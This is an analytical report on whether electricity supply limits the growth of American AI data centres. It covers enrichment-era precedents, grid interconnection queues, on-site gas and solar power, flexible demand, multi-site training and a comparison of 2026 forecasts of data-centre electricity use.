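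The largest build-out is still under way. World output from solar panels rose by about 600 TWh in 2025, a record, and the IEA expects a similar rise in 2026. A rise of 600 TWh averages about 68 GW over the year, although panels produce by day and mostly in summer. China's power stations burned less coal in 2025 even though demand grew 5%, so other sources, chiefly renewables, must have met all of that growth, close to 500 TWh. No American build-out has added close to that much in a year.

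### Uranium enrichment

Power-station campaigns show how fast countries can add supply, but AI is a new source of demand. The closest precedent for a single new use of electricity is uranium enrichment in the 1950s. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, until the uranium can be used in reactors or bombs. The United States used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps running day and night pushed uranium as a gas through long series of porous barriers.

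Writers have exaggerated how much electricity the wartime atomic bomb project used. Kenneth Nichols, the army officer who oversaw the project's engineering district, wrote that its plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had used one seventh of the nation's electricity. The physicist Cameron Reed checked the records for *Kilowatts to Kilotons* and found that Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, its highest sustained consumption of the war. That is an average of 269 MW, or 0.9% of national generation. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of the Tennessee Valley Authority's capacity, which was about an eighth.

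The large increase came with the Cold War. Weapons facilities used at least 2.5% of US electricity in 1953, according to *American Heritage*. By 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission was using 6.7%, according to Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun*, a history of the hydrogen bomb. That figure covers the whole agency, including the reactors that made plutonium, so enrichment alone used somewhat less.

Nichols's figure of one seventh was implausible, so the 6.7% needs checking too. National generation averaged 273 TWh a year from 1943 to 1945. If it then grew by 8% a year, it would have reached about 690 TWh in 1957, and 6.7% of that is 46 TWh, or 5.3 GW of constant load. The Department of Energy's *Paducah Background* gives a peak draw of 3 GW for the enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The power stations serving a newer plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, could generate another 2.4 GW. Oak Ridge and the plutonium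 reactors needed more, but not every site would have run at its peak all year, so 6.7% is plausible.

The Portsmouth enrichment plant was built quickly. The AEC announced its expansion in April 1952, President Truman signed the funding bill in July, and the agency chose the site in August, according to the PORTS Virtual Museum. In October, utilities in the region formed the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) to supply the plant with power, and within two weeks signed a 25-year power agreement with the AEC. Both of OVEC's coal-fired stations began operating in 1955. The plant was fully running by March 1956, less than four years after the announcement, the Department of Energy reports.

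OVEC's two stations were the largest that private industry had built. Time reported that the enrichment plant would need more electricity than New York City and that OVEC proposed to sell $420 million in bonds and notes to pay for the stations. New power lines to the site matched the highest voltage then in use in the United States, according to the PORTS Virtual Museum's *Construction Begins*.

Even with that priority, late equipment and labour trouble delayed both power stations the AEC had contracted for near its Paducah plant, the TVA's chairman said, according to Time. The TVA was to build one and a group of private utilities the other. The AEC's expansion also took more than 11% of a year's US nickel production and about a third of the country's stainless steel, according to Rhodes.

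No AI site yet draws as much power as Paducah did, though Microsoft's Fairwater campus should come close in 2028. Paducah is a rare, government-backed precedent for facilities that use several gigawatts. Epoch AI once called such facilities unprecedented, comparing them with aluminium smelters, which draw up to about one gigawatt.

The Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) share of US electricity use rose by about four percentage points between 1953 and 1957, or one point a year. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, using a federal laboratory's estimates, reports that US data centres of all kinds used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of national demand. Finan (2026), writing for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, cites an EPRI estimate that their share could grow from 4–5% now to 9–17% by the end of the decade. Reaching 9% would require growth at about the AEC's pace, and reaching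 17% would require about three times that pace.

The AEC also took a smaller part of the grid's growth than these shares suggest. On the 8% assumption, its use rose from about 13 TWh in 1953 to 46 TWh in 1957, an increase of about 8 TWh a year. The country was adding about 40 TWh a year, so other customers got four fifths of the growth. If the IEA is right, American data centres will take about half of the country's growth to 2030.

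The boom ended because the government had enough enriched uranium. The Portsmouth plant turned mainly to fuel for commercial reactors in the 1960s, and the first diffusion plant at Oak Ridge stopped production in 1964, according to the Department of Energy. Portsmouth stopped enriching uranium in 2001 and Paducah in 2013. OVEC's power stations kept running after they lost their customer, and since 2003 OVEC has supplied all their output to its member utilities.

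### Doubling against the grid

Fast growth from a small base is common. By Epoch AI's count, mobile phone adoption doubled every year from 1980 to 1987. Solar capacity grew 1.5-fold a year from 2001 to 2010, and the number of sequenced human genomes grew 3.3-fold a year from 2008 to 2015. None of these needed a large share of national electricity as it grew. AI's power use could also double for years while it was too small for grid planners to notice, but in the United States it is no longer that small.

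Suppose that American AI drew 15 GW on average at the end of 2025, a round number slightly above an assumed 72% US share of the 18 GW that AI-focused sites worldwide averaged that year. A constant 15 GW uses 131 TWh a year, about 3% of the country's electricity. If the load doubles every year, it adds 131 TWh in the first year, 263 TWh in the second and 526 TWh in the third. Even the first year's increase exceeds the 100 TWh a year that the whole country added at its fastest, for all customers combined.

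After five doublings, the load would be 480 GW, slightly more than the 477 GW that all US power plants produced on average in 2023.

Suppose instead that the grid grows and all the added electricity goes to AI, so that homes, cars and factories together use no more than they do today. A 4,400 TWh grid growing 3.5% a year adds 154 TWh in the first year, enough for 17.6 GW of constant load. By the end of 2030, AI would draw a little over 100 GW and use about 18% of US electricity. That share is slightly above the top of EPRI's range for all data centres.

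The table repeats the calculation for other growth rates. The last column gives the year in which a load that starts at 15 GW and doubles every year would exceed what the grid had added.

| Growth of the US grid, all of it going to AI | Added in first year | AI load at end of 2030 | Doubling outgrows it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TWh a year, as in the 1970s to 1990s | 100 TWh | 72 GW | 2026 |
| 3.5% a year, as McKinsey projects | 154 TWh | 109 GW | 2027 |
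| 5% a year, as in China in 2025 | 220 TWh | 154 GW | 2028 |
| 8% a year, as in the 1950s | 352 TWh | 251 GW | 2029 |

The rates differ more than threefold, but the date when annual doubling fails moves by only three years. The starting load also matters little. EPRI put US AI capacity at about 5 GW in 2025, a third of the figure used here. Starting there would delay the dates by only about two years, because a load that doubles annually triples in less time than that. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that US AI power will stop doubling annually by around the end of the decade, but very unsure of its level in 2030.

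The enrichment precedent gives a figure near the bottom of the range. On the rough estimates above, the AEC's electricity use grew about 38% a year from 1953 to 1957. At that rate, 15 GW becomes 75 GW by the end of 2030. The 1953 share was "at least" 2.5%. If it was higher, growth was slower and the 2030 figure would be lower.

Moving the growth abroad would let it continue only a little longer. If the 155 TWh that AI-focused sites used worldwide in 2025 doubled every year, the increase in 2029 would be about 1,240 TWh, more than the world's total electricity use is likely to grow that year.

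Compute could still grow quickly after power stopped doubling. Growth from 15 GW to 109 GW in five years is about 49% a year. If chips also do 40% more work per watt each year, computing capacity doubles annually. That is slower than the 2.5-fold annual growth in AI chip sales since 2024.

### A floor or a ceiling

Past growth usually reflected what customers wanted, though all these calculations use it to measure what the electricity industry can do. American generation was flat after 2005 because demand was flat, as it was across the advanced economies for about 15 years. The independent power producers went bankrupt because they had built too much, and enrichment shrank when the military had enough uranium. Utilities in the 1970s cancelled reactors partly because demand grew less than they had expected. In each case the industry could have built more if someone had wanted to pay for it.

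AI developers may be willing to pay high prices for electricity, because leaving chips they have already bought idle would cost them more. Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the infrastructure that powers the chips in a large training run would cost only about 40% as much as the chips themselves. In this respect AI developers are more like the AEC than the households and factories behind most of the historical record. On this argument, the United States could add more than 100 TWh a year.

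Epoch AI recognised the same problem in its estimate of how much power American data centres could get by 2030. It relied on growth forecasts from utilities and analysts, but noted that forecasts of actual growth probably understate the feasible growth.

Existing power plants could also supply part of a new load by running for more hours, so generation can rise for a while without new construction. The plants that averaged 477 GW in 2023 could have produced about 1,200 GW at full output, but grid operators need much of the difference for hot afternoons, cold nights and repairs, and some plants depend on the weather.

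Ritchie cautions that generation figures measure only what power plants produced, so they leave out unmet demand. If grid operators already turn away data centres, recent growth rates understate how much electricity AI companies want and may reflect limits on supply.

This floor is less certain than it looks. The industry that added 100 TWh a year in the 1970s had built up its factories, crews and planning staff over decades of expansion. American suppliers today have been through a long period of almost no growth, while Chinese suppliers never stopped building. The United States may therefore need several years to return to its old pace, however much AI companies offer to pay, and the table shows that annual doubling would exceed that pace in the first year.

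## How quickly power can be supplied to new data centres

A company with chips to install needs electricity at a particular site by a particular date, regardless of how much capacity the national grid could add over a decade. Before the site can get that electricity, power plants must have capacity to spare, the grid operator must study the new load, the utility may have to build lines and substations, manufacturers must deliver transformers and turbines, and regulators must issue permits. Several of these steps now take three years or more.

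### Capacity at the peak

Grid operators plan for the worst hours of the year, so they credit each power plant only with what it is likely to deliver then. This credit is called effective load-carrying capability. PJM, which runs the grid across 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, credits 100 MW of nuclear capacity as 95 MW, gas as 78 MW, onshore wind as 34 MW and solar as 13 MW. The United States has added 172 GW of generating capacity since 2010, but CSIS applied PJM's credits to the whole country and found that effective capacity had stagnated and perhaps fallen, as coal plants closed and wind and solar farms opened.

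Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, made a similar count from a database of 40,000 generators. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of data-centre construction and power equipment. They expect the US to add about 15 GW of effective capacity a year for all users, while data centres add 21 GW of demand in 2026 alone. On their estimates, the spare capacity left after peak demand and required reserves runs out by 2027. Utilities and developers are adding gas plants too slowly to prevent this, at less than 10 GW a year in 2026 and 2027.

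PJM's auction to secure capacity for 2027–28 left a reserve margin of 14.4% against a target of 20%, about 6.5 GW short. High prices have so far brought little new supply. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, report that PJM's next auction, in July 2026, attracted only about 525 MW of new resources, although forecast demand had risen by about 2 GW. They suggest that investors may stop building while demand is still growing because each new plant lowers the market price their existing plants earn. Investors also don't know how many of the planned data centres will open.

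Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) attributes the problem to delivering electricity, and Allianz's *Thinking fast, building slow* also concludes that generating capacity is not the critical bottleneck. These conclusions can be reconciled with the view that generation is scarce, because American power plants could produce far more electricity in ordinary hours but have little to spare in the few hours when supply is tightest. On the main Texas grid, 42% of capacity went unused half the time in 2024.

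### The queue

A new power plant has to wait for permission to connect to the grid. Works in Progress reports that the median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

The grid operator first simulates the network at peak demand with the new plant added, and estimates the cost of any upgrades the plant would require. The developer then decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point. If the developer continues, the operator works out the physical connection and quotes a second cost. If the developer accepts, the two sides sign an agreement and the utility starts building. The median project that signed an agreement in 2023 took 34 months to reach that agreement.

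Withdrawals delay the projects behind them in the queue. The operator studies each project assuming that the upgrades assigned to earlier ones will be built, so when a developer pulls out, it may have to redo the later studies. One such restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running. Entering the queue has cost almost nothing, which encourages developers to file speculative requests, or to file the same project in several places to find the cheapest. Developers have withdrawn 72% of all requests made since 2000. Operators now study projects in groups and ask for larger deposits, but the backlog has kept growing.

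The 55-month figure covers only power plants. Data centres join a separate queue, for which there is less evidence. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses the power-plant queue as a stand-in and estimates waits of 2.5 to 5 years, depending on the state. In early 2025, CSIS reported waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. In Texas, requests to connect data centres totalled 143.5 GW in October 2025, while the record peak demand for the whole grid was 85.9 GW. Most of these data centres will never be built, but the grid operator still has to deal with the requests.

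Texas's grid operator connects power plants faster than any other in the United States. It lets a plant start before the utility has finished grid upgrades, provided the plant reduces its output when lines are full. Other operators offer a similar option, but developers of 87% of the capacity in their queues choose the slower, guaranteed service, because the faster one disqualifies them from payments for being available when demand peaks.

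### Equipment, lines and permits

Gas turbines, and the transformers that connect a power plant to the grid, now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months historically, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. As a result, a gas plant now takes at least four years to develop, up from about two. The most efficient type, which uses its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, takes four to six years.

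Other estimates of the wait for turbines are longer. Crosier and colleagues give five to seven years. Holbrook, Boswall and Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, another SemiAnalysis study, find that manufacturers have no open slots until after 2030. The wait depends on the turbine model and on how much the buyer will pay. Holders of earlier slots resell them, in one public case for 16% above the original price, or 46% once all costs were included. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build after the equipment arrives.

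Utilities also push back the dates they promise for supplying power. Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it cannot get transformers or high-voltage breakers sooner. The utility usually pays no penalty. Very large sites are also limited by the capacity of transmission lines. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6–7 GW over long distances, so a 5 GW campus would need most of a corridor's capacity. Ontiveros and colleagues expect no major expansion of long-distance transmission before the 2030s.

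Fixing the queue would not remove the obstacles that projects face afterwards. In PJM, projects totalling about 57 GW have finished their studies and have an agreement signed or on offer. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects with fully signed agreements because regulators refused permits, equipment came late or lenders backed out. Permits caused 29% of the changes to project schedules in PJM between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply-chain delays caused 23%.

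### Gas plants at the data centre

A company that cannot wait for the grid can generate its own electricity on site. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. The University of Houston finds that many developers are turning to on-site, or "behind-the-meter", power for the same reason.

Holbrook and colleagues at SemiAnalysis count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for behind-the-meter power at AI sites, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026 alone. They expect about 3 GW of data-centre capacity to be running this way by the end of the year. The 75 GW deserves some caution because SemiAnalysis sells this order data, and a booming market helps its sales. But the firm excludes mere announcements and reports that some buyers have ordered turbines without having a site.

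The orders are also measured in generator capacity, whereas the 3 GW is IT power. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, uses more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, or over 2.1 GW, to supply 1.4 GW of IT power. The extra capacity covers cooling, losses and engines that are out of service. At that ratio, 75 GW of generators would support about 50 GW of IT power, still about 16 times what is running.

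Turbine shortages have held this route back less than CSIS's early-2025 account suggests, because many buyers now order reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines, or fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, instead. Utilities rarely buy either, so data centres do not have to compete with them. Twelve manufacturers had large off-grid orders from data centres in 2025, and 22 have them now. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and the engine maker INNIO plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030.

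Permits are harder to get around. Federal rules require a full review, which can add years, for a typical plant that could emit more than 250 tons of any regulated pollutant a year. With good controls, a gas generator emits about 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a plant running all year would exceed 250 tons at about 259 MW. Gigawatt campuses are several times larger, so developers look for ways to stay under the threshold.

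Project Jupiter, a campus planned for Oracle in New Mexico, shows how this can go wrong. Its developer applied for two separate gas plants and asked the state to cap emissions from one of them at 248.9 tons. The regulator thought a limit so close to the threshold was unenforceable. The developer lowered both caps, received more than 7,000 public comments, and in April 2026 withdrew the applications and redesigned the project around fuel cells that would emit about 37 tons. In August the state's Supreme Court paused the new permit proceeding. The pipeline, due in August 2026, is also late. Its builder now expects it in February 2027, while Holbrook and colleagues expect first gas in April or May and full supply in mid-2028.

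A developer in Texas, by contrast, got a standard permit for a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in under four weeks, for a $900 fee. Such differences between states affect where companies build. xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 in Mississippi, just across the state line from the data centre, which let it run turbines without an air permit for up to a year as "temporary" units. This is now being challenged in federal court.

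Running a data centre without the grid is also technically difficult. Thousands of chips working in step can raise or lower a site's load by tens of megawatts within a second. At xAI's first Memphis site, the load swung by 10–20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. On a large grid, the spinning mass of the generators would have absorbed much of them.

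Even so, developers have moved faster than careful observers expected. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power. By September 2026, OpenAI's 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County was about to start operating.

### Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels need neither a pipeline nor a turbine, and Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a solar plant with batteries takes 24 months to build. They modelled a training site with 100,000 H100 chips at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. The site needs about 131 MW at its peak, and each power system had to meet the full load in at least 99% of hours.

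Off-grid solar is rarely the cheapest source of power per kilowatt-hour. In West Texas it costs about 27 cents with the cheaper of two designs, while grid power in Houston costs 5.5 cents. The cost of off-grid solar depends more on the longest cloudy spell, which the batteries must last through, than on average sunshine. It costs 21 cents at a site in western Colorado and 61 cents at one in foggy northern California, though the two get almost the same annual sunlight.

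The ranking changes when the authors add a charge for delay. For every hour that the chips are not running because the site has no power, the model adds $2.40 per chip, the going rent for an H100:

adjusted cost per kWh = (construction + running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered, with future costs and electricity both discounted

| Power source | Time to power | Cheapest option, share of locations | Same, if gas takes 3 years |
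|---|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries, off-grid | 2 years | 85% | 55% |
| Gas turbines, off-grid | 4 years | almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years | 15% | 9% |

A year without power costs the site roughly $2.1 billion (100,000 × 8,760 hours × $2.40). The site draws about 100 MW on average, so paying 27 cents per kWh for electricity instead of 5.5 costs about $190 million more a year. Starting one year sooner would therefore pay for about 11 years of the more expensive power, before discounting.

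The charge for delay probably overstates what many companies would lose. It counts the full rent on the chips without subtracting their cost, as if the company had already bought them. A company that times its chip purchases to match its power supply loses only the profit it would have made. Newkirk and colleagues also calculated the chip value at which solar and the grid cost the same. The median across locations was $1.61 an hour, and below that value the grid is cheaper in at least half of the locations.

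The model also omits reciprocating engines, which off-grid buyers increasingly order, so the 85% comes from a comparison that leaves out one of the strongest alternatives. It assumes that developers can get hundreds or thousands of acres without delay, and some of the equipment in its cheapest design is not yet on the market. Experience is limited to much smaller sites. Since June 2025 the data-centre company Crusoe has run a data centre in Nevada on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup, and it reported 99.2% availability over seven months.

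### Using the grid's idle hours

The grid has spare capacity except in the hours of highest demand, so a data centre that switched off in those hours could connect without new power plants. According to Epoch AI, Norris and colleagues at Duke University (2025) estimated that the grid could take on 76 GW of new load if the new data centres cut back for 22 hours a year (0.25% of the year). Partial cuts could spread the same reduction over more hours. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* presents the study as a challenge to the consensus that AI requires an expensive expansion of the grid.

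If a chip rents for $2.40 an hour, losing 22 hours a year would cost the data centre only $53 per chip, out of about $21,000 in annual rent. A site with batteries or backup generators might lose nothing. Some AI companies already accept much longer interruptions. Meta designs many of its AI data centres for 99% availability, which allows 88 hours a year without power, and builds them with no backup generators.

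Little of the 76 GW is in use, mainly because the rules don't yet account for flexible demand. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* explains that utilities plan connections as if every customer drew full power at once. Electricity markets can reward generators for cutting output when there is too much power, but no comparable scheme rewards large users for cutting demand when there is too little. Some governments have started to require such cuts by law. Texas adopted a gentler version in 2026, under which a flexible data centre can connect at full size if the grid operator may reduce its power draw, say from 150 MW to 100 MW, until new lines are ready. Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could free tens of gigawatts, but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow adoption in the near term.

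SemiAnalysis expects data centres to add 21 GW in 2026. At that rate, they would use up 76 GW in less than four years. Existing plants would have to burn more fuel to serve the new load, and each site would still need a local power line with spare capacity.

### Training across several sites

A company can also spread one training run over several regions, so that no single utility has to supply several gigawatts. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training data. The sites then combine their results and update all the copies before starting the next batch. Nvidia has tested the method between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

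Epoch AI worked out what a 10 GW training run spread across many sites would need. Its detailed design uses 23 sites (a dozen in the summary), each next to an existing gas plant in the eastern United States with 300–800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km ring of optical fibre would connect them. The run would last 100 days and use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times as much as Grok 4's training.

The run would process 2,000 trillion tokens in about 1.8 million batches of 1.1 billion, one every 4.8 seconds. The sites must exchange results after each batch, and to keep the slowdown under 5%, each exchange must take less than about a quarter of a second. Light needs 24 milliseconds to go round the ring. Sending the data takes longer because the model has 72 trillion parameters, but links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, would bring the total to about 220 milliseconds.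 The links would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centres.

The drawbacks of spreading computing across several sites are mostly practical. Every link between sites is another thing that can fail, and a company would have to deal with different regulators and labour markets at each site. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to prefer single campuses until they need more than about 10 GW.

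The design also depends on data centres being flexible about when they draw power. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces 2% of what it could because it runs only when demand peaks. A data centre next door could use that capacity for most of the year, but would have to give it up when the grid needed the plant. The 10 GW is therefore probably part of the spare capacity that the Duke researchers counted. Multi-site training makes this capacity easier to use but adds no new supply.

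### Whether electricity is the binding constraint

A constraint binds if relaxing it would increase AI computing. CSIS called electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity in early 2025. Its main evidence was that developers cared more about how soon a site could get power than about the price of power or land, and that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity to run the chips they already had.

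In its 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, Epoch AI also expected power to be the first limit on AI scaling. By December 2025 its view had changed. In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Their main economic argument is that power costs little compared with chips, so AI companies will pay whatever it takes to get it.

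Power is a small part of the cost of building and running an AI data centre. Epoch AI's prices for the 10 GW design imply about $20 billion in servers and $12 billion in buildings for each gigawatt of IT power. Holbrook and colleagues put an off-grid power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt. The plant is about a seventh of the total, so doubling its price would raise the total by 14%. Electricity is also a small part of running costs. An H100 uses about one kilowatt, including its share of the server and cooling. At West Texas solar prices, that power costs 27 cents an hour, or 11% of the chip's $2.40 hourly rent. On Houston grid power, the share is about 2%.

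Holbrook and colleagues go further and calculate that a power plant can pay for itself in 20 days, because a gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year from selling access to AI models. That looks like a best case. Three months earlier, SemiAnalysis had put the figure in the tens of billions. But the plant would pay for itself quickly even with much less revenue. A gigawatt runs about 760,000 H100s, which would rent for $16 billion a year, enough to cover the cost of the plant in about four months.

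High bids, though, increase total power only where factories expand, as the engine makers are doing, or where rules let data centres use idle capacity. A company that buys someone else's turbine slot gets its plant sooner, but the seller or the next buyer gets one later. The same can happen with electricity. In the Texas market that Crosier and colleagues model, data centres tolerate much higher prices than other customers do. In the model, if data-centre demand grows by 6 GW a year and nobody builds new plants, prices double in ten years and the other customers use less electricity.

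The events of 2026 support parts of both positions. Developers have shown they can get large amounts of power without waiting for the grid, and two years is a plausible time for a solar plant, or for an engine plant in a state with easy permits. But these attempts often fail or run late, as Project Jupiter and the 24 GW of abandoned plants in PJM show. Power limits have clearly delayed individual sites and pushed them towards Texas and other states where permits are easy to get.

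It may have reduced the total amount of American AI computing, but that is harder to tell. The record for power at a single site has kept doubling every ten months, which suggests the industry has not reached its limit. But the grid still serves most American data centres, and only about 3 GW runs on behind-the-meter plants, so most of the growth so far has used spare grid capacity. If that runs out in 2027, as Ontiveros and colleagues expect, new sites will depend much more on the 75 GW of ordered equipment. That would be a harder test of Epoch AI's argument than any so far. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, is more cautious, saying that nobody yet knows whether chips, sites, grid connections, politics or something else will determine how much of the projected demand becomes actual consumption.

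China has the opposite mix of resources. Fortune (2025) reports that Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there "treated energy availability as a given". China connected 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the US, according to an analyst cited in the Delaware Valley Journal. Most of it was wind and solar, which contribute less to meeting peak demand, but 54 GW was coal and gas.

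Despite all that power, China has far less AI computing than the United States. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China and 72% to the United States. China seems more likely to be held back by its supply of advanced chips than by electricity.

The comparison shows that ample power is not enough to build AI computing at scale. Power can still matter in the United States, where chips are much easier to get and one more gigawatt at the right site could run hundreds of thousands of them.

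## Forecasts of data-centre demand and how earlier ones turned out

Power plants and transmission lines take longer to build than data centres, so utilities have to commit money based on forecasts of how much electricity the data centres will use. Forecasts made in 2026 of American data centres' electricity use in 2030 range from under 400 TWh to more than 800 TWh. Much of the spread arises because forecasters count different things. Some count the servers manufacturers expect to ship, some the buildings developers have planned, and some the AI chips factories expect to deliver.

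### Counting servers

In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government research laboratory, forecast that US data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030. They estimate how many servers will be running each year from market-research firms' figures for past and expected shipments, assuming that an AI server stays in use for five years. They multiply that number by the average power a server draws, add storage and networking equipment, and multiply by the building's PUE.

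A server's average draw depends on how busy it is:

average power = power when busy × utilisation + power when idle × (1 − utilisation)

Utilisation here means the share of a server's full computing capacity that is used over a year. The Berkeley Lab team assumes 80% for servers that train models. It assumes 20% in 2030 for servers that answer users' requests, because operators need enough of them for the busiest hours. An idle AI server draws 20% of its rated power, according to laboratory measurements.

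A server that draws 80% of its rated power when busy and 20% when idle averages 32% over a year if it is busy 20% of the time. If utilisation and idle power are both 30% instead, the average is 45%, and the server uses about 40% more electricity. When Smith and colleagues made similar changes in their full model, the national total rose from 649 to 782 TWh, the largest effect of any assumption they varied alone. Neither the 20% utilisation nor the 20% idle power is well established. Industry experts told the team that idle power might reach 50% of the rating at commercial AI sites, while a hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported 20%. Berkeley Lab's previous report, from 2024, assumed 40% utilisation for servers that answer users, and no published measurements settle the matter.

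Shipments are uncertain too. Buyers place orders only six months to two years ahead, so the figures for 2030 are analysts' estimates of future sales. The newest forecasts of how many AI chips will ship in 2030 are up to half below earlier ones, while revenue forecasts have risen, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. The team also assumes that all custom AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, run in the United States, because it has no data on how many run abroad. This probably makes its estimate somewhat too high.

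The Berkeley Lab model estimates how much electricity the expected servers would use if all of them were installed in buildings with power, so it does not account for limits on electricity supply.

The IEA counts servers worldwide and makes some allowance for bottlenecks. In the central scenario of its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), data centres use about 950 TWh in 2030, nearly double the 485 TWh of 2025, and AI-focused sites triple their use to 465 TWh. A year earlier the agency had projected 945 TWh, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp.

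The IEA had reasons to raise the figure by more. Developers' plans would at least double the world's installed capacity if they built everything, and large technology companies were increasing their capital spending by 75% in 2026. But AI chips need a lot of high-bandwidth memory, and analysts estimate that its makers can supply enough for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. A new memory factory takes about two years to start up. The IEA now expects its "Lift-Off" scenario, which assumes faster adoption of AI, to stay close to the central scenario until about 2030 and diverge afterwards. In November its World Energy Outlook put the 2030 total at 1,000 TWh, with AI sites causing about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

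### Counting projects and chips

*Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026), from the electricity-industry research body EPRI, bases its low, medium and high scenarios on state-level data about data centres in operation, under construction and announced. Mytton notes that the result depends on assumptions about how many announced sites will open and how heavily they will run. He treats a project list as a record of where developers want power.

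Project lists include sites that will never open and leave out unannounced sites. xAI had a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky, so a site that opens in 2030 may not be on any list before 2029.

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, has made one forecast from projects and another from chips. Its base case counts only the projects it considers likely to go ahead. Utility Dive (2026) reports that the base case is 118 GW of US data-centre demand in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. BloombergNEF added about 100 GW of projects to its list in a year. The list has more than 70 projects of about a gigawatt or more, some as large as 10 GW, so a single project can now change the total noticeably.

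BloombergNEF's forecast from expected chip deliveries is 160 GW in 2030, 42 GW higher than its other forecast, and 207 GW in 2033. Counting chips avoids including speculative sites, since a company that has paid for chips will probably want to run them. But forecasters then have to guess how many chips will go abroad, and they can't tell from deliveries whether the rest will have a building with power. If both forecasts were right, chips needing 42 GW would arrive in the United States without data centres to run them.

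BloombergNEF does not expect chip supply to be a bottleneck, according to Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026), but the IEA disagrees. US data centres had about 47 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, so reaching 160 GW means adding about 23 GW a year. The United States has been getting about 72% of the world's AI compute. If it got the same share of the 25 GW that memory makers can support, it would have 18 GW of servers, or about 22 GW with cooling and losses. The forecast would therefore need almost all of that supply at first, and memory makers would have to keep expanding afterwards.

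### The 2026 forecasts compared

| Forecaster and date | What it counts | Covers | 2030 forecast | Share of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, June | server shipments | US data centres | 649 TWh (521–843) | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI, February | projects | US data centres | 383–793 TWh | 9–17% |
| BloombergNEF, July | likely projects | US data centres | 118 GW | about 12% |
| BloombergNEF, July | chip deliveries | US data centres | 160 GW | no figure |
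| Epoch AI, July | recent trend | US AI sites only | up to 100 GW | no figure |
| IEA, April | server shipments | world | 950 TWh | about 3% |
| IEA, November | server shipments | world | 1,000 TWh | no figure |

The forecasts in gigawatts measure capacity, which data centres do not fully use. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh is an average draw of 74 GW, but Smith and colleagues convert it to 148 GW of grid connections because data centres use only about half the capacity they request. The IEA's figures imply a similar rate. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* (2026) gives the IEA's count as 120 GW of capacity worldwide now and another 120 GW before 2030. If that 240 GW used 1,000 TWh a year, it would run at 48% of capacity.

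BloombergNEF's forecast of 118 GW is much lower than Berkeley Lab's 148 GW, but both expect data centres to use about 12% of US electricity. The gap comes mainly from different assumptions about how much capacity goes unused.

Data centres' share of US electricity also depends on how fast other demand grows. Berkeley Lab calculates the share using a forecast from NERC, the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, which implies US demand of about 5,500 TWh in 2030, or growth of 5% a year from 2024. The IEA expects about 2% a year. US demand was 4,195 TWh in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*, so 2% annual growth would bring it to about 4,630 TWh by 2030. If data centres grew as Berkeley Lab expects and all other demand as the IEA expects, data centres would use about 13% of the total. NERC's total may already include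 utilities' optimistic forecasts for data centres, in which case Berkeley Lab's 11.8% is too low.

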